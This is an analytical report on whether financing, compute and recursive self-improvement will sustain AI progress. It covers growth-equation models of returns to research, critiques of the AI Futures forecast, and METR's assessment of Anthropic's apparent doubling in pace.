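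Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors lent nearly 50 billion dollars for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was below 9 billion a year. Suppliers guaranteed most of the debt. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed 30 billion, and lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on most of that. They charged 8.5 per cent on the 4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks last for repayment. Credit is available today, but few companies carry the risk. Google, which guarantees the rent on the data centres, spent more than it brought in during the third quarter.

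Epoch AI has become more guarded about the longer run. Its earlier report, *AI in 2030*, forecast that exponential growth would continue to 2030 on all the main trends. In May 2026 its researcher Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will reach that share in about three years.

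After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. You thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. He doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because companies that stop raising their spending still add chips each year, and the chips keep improving.

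### What could replace a slowing input

People who expect the curves to continue reply that something else will take over when spending slows, and efficiency is the obvious candidate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. That would spread today's abilities widely, but it would not by itself extend the frontier. That would require the best models to keep gaining about 14 ECI points a year after the largest training runs stopped growing at their old pace.

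*METR Time Horizons* points out that training with reinforcement learning roughly doubled the pace of progress in 2024 and 2025, although compute costs grew no faster than before. This counts against a strict version of Whitfill's rule, under which the horizon can grow faster only if compute does. But reinforcement learning can't keep expanding that fast, so companies would need another method to repeat the gain. A model that clearly beats an older one trained with as much compute would be evidence of such a method. Outsiders can seldom make that comparison, because companies rarely publish their compute figures.

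AI revenue could also pay for the chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and reached a rate of 105 billion dollars a year by August 2026. If it tripled every year, it would reach 945 billion by August 2028, not far below the shortfall of 1.2 trillion in the table. But not all of that revenue is available to spend on chips, and what the two companies pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing is already counted in the cloud companies' cash flow. Revenue growth also has a limit, because the paper notes that revenue tripling every year would match the whole world economy in about six years.

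If revenue is replacing outside money, the two companies should together pass 300 billion dollars a year by about August 2027, and the cloud companies' cash flow should grow much faster than 23 per cent. If borrowing grows faster than revenue, spending will stay on its curve only as long as lenders are willing to wait.

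## Work out whether the feedback grows or fades

If companies stop raising their spending, AI systems might compensate by doing the research that improves AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends mainly on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

### The growth equation

Economists model the growth of ideas with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. For AI software it reads

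dA/dt = c·S^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the software, measured for example by its algorithmic efficiency. S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they are only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

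growth rate of A = c·S^λ / A^β

If effort S stays the same and β is 1, each doubling of software A halves its growth rate. To keep growth steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Software then doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles. This ratio is the returns to research, r.

So far people have directed the research, and effort has grown because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same hardware can run twice as many. S therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter when r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β, and longer when r is below 1.

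The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one recent estimate of the present pace.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 17 months | 26 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 1 | 23 months | 45 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 36 months | 11 years | 102 years |

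At r = 1.2, all the doublings together take 7.7 times as long as the first, so the formula reaches infinity after 35 months, much as the 1960 population curve reached it in 2026. At r = 0.7, the same software takes a century to double 20 times. But the second doubling would take 3.9 months at r = 1.2 and 5.5 months at r = 0.7, and noise in measurements of software progress could easily hide that difference.

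Shrinking doubling times don't always lead to infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the economists' equation creates that impression because it raises A to a power. If growth followed dA/dt = A·log A instead, successive doublings would take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of a fixed period. They keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, so the curve outruns every exponential and still never becomes infinite. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent of A, 1 + λ − β, so his values of r aren't comparable with the ones here.)

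### How large is r?

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace took the chip industry 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This implies a high r, though sceptics cite it as evidence against an AI explosion. Over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so r was about 5. Ideas got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to cancel the benefit of extra effort. Chip progress didn't explode, because people did the research and better chips don't produce more people. Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well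 as staff. A feedback loop on fixed hardware adds only labour, so its r would be lower.

The most prominent recent estimate for AI itself is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its values of r come from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third rules out a fading loop.

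Compute also grew quickly in the years these data cover. Some of the progress that the study attributes to researchers may have come from that added compute, in which case r on fixed hardware is lower than the estimates. But most estimates leave out gains made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Counting authors is a crude measure of effort and could distort r either way.

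Forethought's earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also found that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. It adds little independent support, though, because it too compared software progress with the number of human researchers, and its two authors are among the 22. These data justify perhaps an even chance that r is above 1 on fixed hardware.

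Chan and colleagues also work out how quickly progress would accelerate if their central estimates held. They average the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a 4.5-month doubling, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months.

The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of crowding. Steady past growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so we can keep r the same and set λ to 1, which makes β about 0.72. The tenfold speed-up then takes 23 months. If software efficiency triples every year, as some estimates suggest, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up takes more than three years. These changes double the time to a tenfold speed-up while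 r stays the same.

### What the equation leaves out

AI laboratories need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If labour and compute are substitutes, a larger workforce can manage with the same chips, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully. If they are complements, the new researchers mostly wait for chips. Economists measure how easily one input replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when replacement is easier. In a laboratory where both inputs matter equally, having 100 times as many researchers but no more chips would raise effective research effort 30-fold at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, effective effort would not quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers could only double it.

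Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. If they do, labour and compute look like complements, and software alone can't produce an explosion. If experiments can stay small, labour and compute look like substitutes. Researchers already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, but some improvements help only at large scale, and small experiments would miss them.

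Tasks that AI can't do also limit the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than others, which could cause short growth spurts. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to build a model, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, the model still takes half as much as before, so efficiency has only doubled. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

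The equation also treats λ as fixed however large the workforce becomes. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that more AI agents and more compute will bring more loss and repetition, which would mean that λ falls as S grows. Economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows what λ would be for a workforce a thousand times larger than today's.

Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, but in the 17-month projection the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time of three months, each model could still be far better than the last, but there would be only four a year. Companies can save time by improving an existing model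 instead of training a new one from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far that can go.

Physical limits will eventually push r below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, but according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude first. Genewein and colleagues write that frictions in finite systems usually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before the singularity, and that nobody knows where these frictions would set in for AI research.

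The equation underestimates the feedback in one way, because it includes better software running more AI researchers but not making them more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" for that reason. A company that could choose between more researchers and better ones would presumably pick whichever helped most, and a single brilliant researcher may solve problems that mediocre ones can't, however many of them there are.

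### Is the loop strong enough yet?

All of this assumes that AI does the whole job, which it doesn't in 2026. Naam notes that in Anthropic's own chart of its research, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore test a condition that also applies while people are still involved. They ask whether a slight improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement of the same size, without extra people or chips. If it does, progress can accelerate by itself.

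They measure ability in ECI points and estimate, from how scores rise with training compute, that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort for every point.

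Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by roughly half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

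To reach the threshold, research productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points. Even the fourfold gain is probably too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and helping an engineer write code faster speeds up only part of the research. In METR's survey of technical workers, the self-reported gain was 1.4- to 2-fold, which would leave the loop four to seven times too weak. Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger implies a true gain of 1.3- to 1.6-fold in this calculation. So he and Cunningham's team may disagree mostly about how much AI helps researchers today.

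The average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose only 1.2-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight. The latest rate would then be 15 per cent per point, at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing this way, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

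The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for everything companies do to improve a model. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent. That is below the 9 per cent that Anthropic's survey implies, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. However, the tenfold figure doesn't fit the rest of the calibration. Fivefold growth in training compute would add about 10 ECI points a year and tenfold growth in efficiency another 15, but Epoch AI measures about 14 points in total. A threefold efficiency gain would bring the total to about 18, which is closer.

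OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds the agents useful, but the figure also means that research effort is growing much faster than before. If software progress doesn't speed up to match, the returns to research are lower than the older data suggest.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold, but they cite Cunningham's paper for this, so their agreement isn't a second measurement.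 In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave 8 per cent.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and the forecasts by Lifland and his colleagues, combines this feedback with a second source of acceleration. Its model extends the time horizon until AI can do all the programming at an AI company, with AI speeding up the research that produces the next systems along the way. The model also has a parameter for how much progress each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the last. A value of 1 means every doubling takes the same amount, while 0.92 means each takes 8 per cent less than the one before.

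The forecast depends heavily on that parameter. In a version of the model older than the one behind the November 2026 forecasts, changing it from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With values chosen to produce a very fast scenario, changing it from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034. Infinitely many doublings together need only 12.5 times as much progress as the first one when the parameter is 0.92, but the total has no limit when it is 1, because every doubling is as hard as the first.

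METR's data can't settle the value, as the online reanalysis showed, so the case for a value below 1 has to come from an argument about tasks. The argument is that AI will one day be able to do any task a person can, however long, more than 80 per cent of the time. Its 80 per cent horizon would then be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

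The argument works if long tasks are difficult mainly because they need more skill, but fails if they are difficult because there are more chances to go wrong. If an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, it will finish 22-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises this 80 per cent horizon to 44 hours, and only an error rate of zero makes it infinite. If companies halve the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially but no faster. People also make mistakes, but they can finish projects that last for years because they notice their mistakes and fix them. The parameter therefore depends partly on how well AI learns to do the same.

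The 2025 version of the model, published with *AI 2027*, drew sharp criticism. In its accelerating scenario, the 80 per cent horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. Critics who went through the code noticed that such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, wherever it starts. Lifland put the horizon needed to replace human programmers at ten years. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the curve gets there in 37 months from 15 minutes and in 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, so a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the result by only eight months.

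The critics also objected that the original simulation treated the 10 per cent figure as certain, although the result depended heavily on it, and that the reasons for the figure were weak. One of those reasons supported the opposite conclusion. The forecasters had argued that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model, and that allowing for this would make progress look more accelerated. But if the older models were finished well before their release dates, the same progress took more time, so growth was slower than the chart suggests.

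Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and the next version of the model included uncertainty about the 10 per cent figure. He still disagreed about method. The project defends the curve on the grounds that it only has to hold until AI can replace programmers, after which the forecast uses a different method. That answers the complaint about infinity but not the one about the starting point, because the curve is supposed to predict when AI will replace programmers.

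In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR cut the AI Futures model down to eight parameters and got a forecast of 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. So a simpler model doesn't necessarily give a later date than the default settings did.

### Which way simple extrapolation errs

Simple extrapolation assumes that software keeps doubling at its present pace. If AI takes over the research and r is above 1, software will improve faster than that until the loop meets a bottleneck or a physical limit. Even if r is below 1, software will often improve at least that fast for the first few years.

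Effort also jumps when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. If effective effort rises only tenfold, with r = 0.7 and β = 1, software progress becomes five times as fast, so a doubling takes 0.9 months instead of 4.5. The loop then fades, but software improves about 200-fold in the 16 months before progress slows to its old pace. An extrapolation from before the takeover would be too low for about five years and too high after that. If a shortage of compute for experiments means that effort only doubles at first, the extrapolation catches up within about two years.

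So far the hardware has been fixed. If companies keep adding chips, a loop with r below 1 doesn't fade away. Research effort then grows at the combined rate of compute and software, g_C + g_A, and software grows r times as fast as effort:

g_A = r·(g_C + g_A), so g_A = g_C·r/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5 software grows as fast as compute, at 0.7 it grows 2.3 times as fast, and at 0.9 nine times as fast. Growth is still exponential in each case, but at a higher rate as r rises. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also covers AI improving chips and the factories that make them. It considers the combined loop very likely to accelerate eventually, even if the software loop alone does not.

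The table gives the error of simple extrapolation after AI has taken over the research, compared with the trend before.

| | Hardware fixed | Compute still growing exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | too low for a few years, then too high | too low if compute grows at least as fast as research effort did before |
| r equal to 1 | too low by a constant factor in speed | increasingly too low |
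| r above 1 | increasingly too low until a limit binds | increasingly too low, and sooner |

None of this applies until AI can do nearly all of the research. Before then, the trend depends on people and chips, and by Cunningham's estimate AI doesn't yet help enough to replace them. If compute growth slows while people are still needed, the extrapolated forecast will be too high, whatever r would have been once AI did the research. If AI takes over the research first, the forecast will probably be too low for at least a couple of years, even with r below 1. For a forecast to 2030, which of these happens first may therefore matter more than whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

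## Look for the speed-up in the data

If AI is already speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first at the companies that use AI most heavily. Anyone who claims this is happening has to show that progress at such a company is faster than it used to be, that the company isn't just catching up with its rivals or spending more, and that AI caused the change. Most people who make this claim show only that progress got faster.

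### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is the assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

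By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This surprised METR because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. The staff disagreed among themselves, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

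The main measurement behind this judgement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

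Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers are unsure how to combine it.

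### A faster pace or a single jump?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice METR made in analysing them. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. All these estimates are above 1, so progress probably got faster, but the size of the change is much less certain.

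A single large improvement can also look like a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's trend line through Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, its next frontier model, scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the old pace. If progress had otherwise continued at 13.6 points a year, the jump would have raised one year's gain to 19.4 points, 1.4 times the usual amount, and the next year's gain would have returned to 13.6. METR's figure of 1.9 corresponds to about 26 points a year, so a jump of this size could explain roughly half of the extra growth.

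The rest depends largely on models that outsiders cannot test. Even *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. The Indian Express reports that METR also had data on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added new unreleased models.

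Models at the end of a series strongly influence the slope, so their dates matter as well as their scores. Suppose a chart dates older models by their release, two months after training ended, and the newest ones by the end of training. Fourteen months of work would appear as twelve, and the recent pace would look 17 per cent too fast. Readers of Anthropic's promised report should check that it dates all the models the same way.

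The AECI also mainly measures tasks that are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. OpenAI's figures give some reason to worry about this, since success on its own research tasks has improved more slowly than benchmarks would predict. But METR also says it could be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

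METR's time horizon can't settle whether progress is speeding up, because recent models are too capable for its task suite to measure well. Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

### Catching up and spending more

A company that starts behind can improve faster than its rivals by copying methods they have already proved, without any new source of speed. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling is a return to a normal pace.

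Anthropic's older trend doesn't look especially slow, though. Its 13.6 points a year is close to the 14 that Epoch AI measures across the industry, if points on the two indices are comparable. (Anthropic's line includes a few months after October 2025, which could make it slightly too steep as a baseline.)

A doubling is harder to reconcile with the scores of publicly released models. If Anthropic gained 26 points a year while the industry gained 14, it would gain a point a month on the industry, and by September 2026 it should have been well ahead of its rivals. But its Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index. Perhaps Anthropic started well behind, or perhaps its lead exists only in models it hasn't released. The steady public trend is good evidence that the whole industry had not doubled its pace by then, but weaker evidence about what one company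 can do internally.

Reasoning models are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. But METR's baseline period already includes more than a year of these models, so they can explain a further acceleration after October 2025 only if companies were still expanding the reinforcement learning behind them. METR does think causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

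Extra spending can't easily explain a doubling in the pace of progress either, even though Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, according to Todd. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, steady exponential growth in compute produces only a steady pace of progress. To double that pace, a company whose compute grows fourfold a year would have to raise that growth to 16-fold a year.

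METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Companies may instead have bought better training data, hired more researchers, or moved compute from one stage of training to another while the total grew as before. METR had data on headcount and on compute in each area of training, so it could look for such changes, but readers can't see how thoroughly it ruled them out.

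Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If improvements get harder to find, Anthropic's progress might have slowed without AI, and some of AI's help would have gone into preventing that slowdown. Comparing current progress with the old pace would then understate AI's contribution.

### What a doubling would require

The ECI calibration by Cunningham and colleagues shows why METR was surprised. In it, fivefold growth in training compute adds about 10.4 points a year and threefold growth in efficiency 7.1, a total of 17.6. To double this total while compute grows as before, efficiency has to add 24.7 points. It must therefore improve about three and a half times as fast as it did:

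(2 × 17.6 − 10.4) / 7.1 ≈ 3.5

For the overall pace to double, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 45-fold each year instead of tripling. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, efficiency would have to grow sevenfold a year. At the high end, 3 times the old pace, it would have to grow nearly 700-fold. If compute still adds 10.4 points but the old total was only 14 points, as Epoch AI measures it, doubling the pace would require efficiency to grow about 15-fold a year.

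"Efficiency" here covers everything that raises the score other than training compute. That includes better data, but also spending more on each problem during the test, which could raise a company's scores without any improvement in its training. METR could check for this because it saw how much Anthropic's agents spent on benchmark tasks. For everyone else, the amount spent per task is one of the most useful figures Anthropic could publish.

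### How much of it is AI?

METR's guess of 80 per cent is for AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not of all its progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without its additional use of AI, Anthropic would progress at a pace of 1.2, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast. The same arithmetic gives a factor of 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3-fold, and 2.1 if it is threefold.

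This helps explain why Anthropic's statements sounded more cautious. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither figure contradicts METR's, because total progress can double even if AI's contribution is less than a factor of two.

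But Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version of the August report gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

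The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to thresholds of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

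The 80 per cent is the weakest of METR's main numbers. Part of the public case for it rests on elimination. Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster, while its staff used AI far more and say it helped a great deal. This reasoning works only if every other explanation has been ruled out, and one very good idea about training, found by people, could also raise several models in a row above the old trend. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and makes few fully independent contributions. Most important improvements therefore still have a human author as well, and how much credit the AI deserves is a matter of judgement.

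### What staff say and how much code they merge

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a gain for one person doesn't translate into the same gain for a company.

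Earlier polls drew similar criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold gain without making clear what it meant or how much it believed the figure. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions.

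METR also has experimental evidence that people misjudge such gains. In a 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools for some randomly chosen tasks and without them for the rest. They took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, but believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

If "20 per cent faster" means a fifth less time, the developers underestimated their working time with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.8). Correcting a 12-fold claim by the same factor would still leave an eightfold gain, but we have no evidence that the error stays the same size for other people and much better tools. The trial tested AI from early 2025, so we can't infer from it whether AI slows developers down in late 2026. It does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

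Since then, METR has surveyed technical workers about how much AI increases the value of their work. In results published in May (METR 2026), respondents said that AI had multiplied this value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind. The March 2025 figure covers roughly the same generation of tools that slowed down the developers in the trial. Value and speed are different, and the respondents did other kinds of work, but the comparison is a reason to suspect that the later figures are also too high.

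Counting code avoids relying on self-reports. In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026) argues that the figure is still informative. He calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can produce. In one such model, research output is proportional to the square root of the code written times the square root of all other inputs, so eight times the code, with the other inputs unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

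Kwa says that others at METR disagree, and the result depends on its assumptions. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to fourfold and the gain in output shrinks to twofold. If coding also makes up only a third of the work, the gain is the cube root of four, or 1.6. One reader of Kwa's post wrote that faster coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. The extra code still has some value, but each line is worth less than before.

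The share of code that AI writes is even weaker evidence of a speed-up. By August, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged. If coding used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time, and AI now writes 90 per cent of the code without any supervision, the researcher saves 36 per cent of the working day and becomes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all of the code, the researcher would be at most 1.7 times as fast. Charts of the share of research that AI leads have the same limitation. They show who does the work, but a company could hand over half of its tasks to AI without finishing its next model any sooner.

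### Do the productivity gains fit the measured pace?

A rough calculation can connect what staff report with what METR measured. It uses the same calibration as before and assumes efficiency improves in proportion to research effort. Effort comes from labour and compute, which matter equally at the start. The table shows how much overall progress speeds up when AI makes researchers more productive but compute keeps growing at the same rate, for three elasticities of substitution between labour and compute.

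| Real gain in researchers' productivity | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 12-fold | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A 12-fold productivity gain is therefore compatible with a company that progresses only twice as fast, but the twofold gain in METR's survey would speed up overall progress by a fifth at most. That is within the 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

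If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. In this calculation, that speed-up requires a real productivity gain of five- to sevenfold at the two higher elasticities. No productivity gain is large enough at an elasticity of 0.5, where even an infinite one would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. So the more someone trusts METR's figures, the less they should believe that a shortage of compute strongly limits AI research, and vice versa. AI could also help in ways the table leaves out, for instance by producing better training data.

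### Findings that would separate the explanations

The rival explanations of Anthropic's acceleration predict different things for the next year or so.

| Explanation | Anthropic's pace | Other companies' pace |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | returns to the industry's pace once Anthropic leads clearly | unchanged |
| Temporary expansion of reinforcement learning | slows when this training takes up a large share of compute | slows at about the same time |
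| AI assistance, held back by compute | stays above the old pace but stops rising | rises as they use similar AI |
| A strengthening feedback loop | keeps rising although compute grows no faster | rises too, unless the best models stay inside Anthropic |

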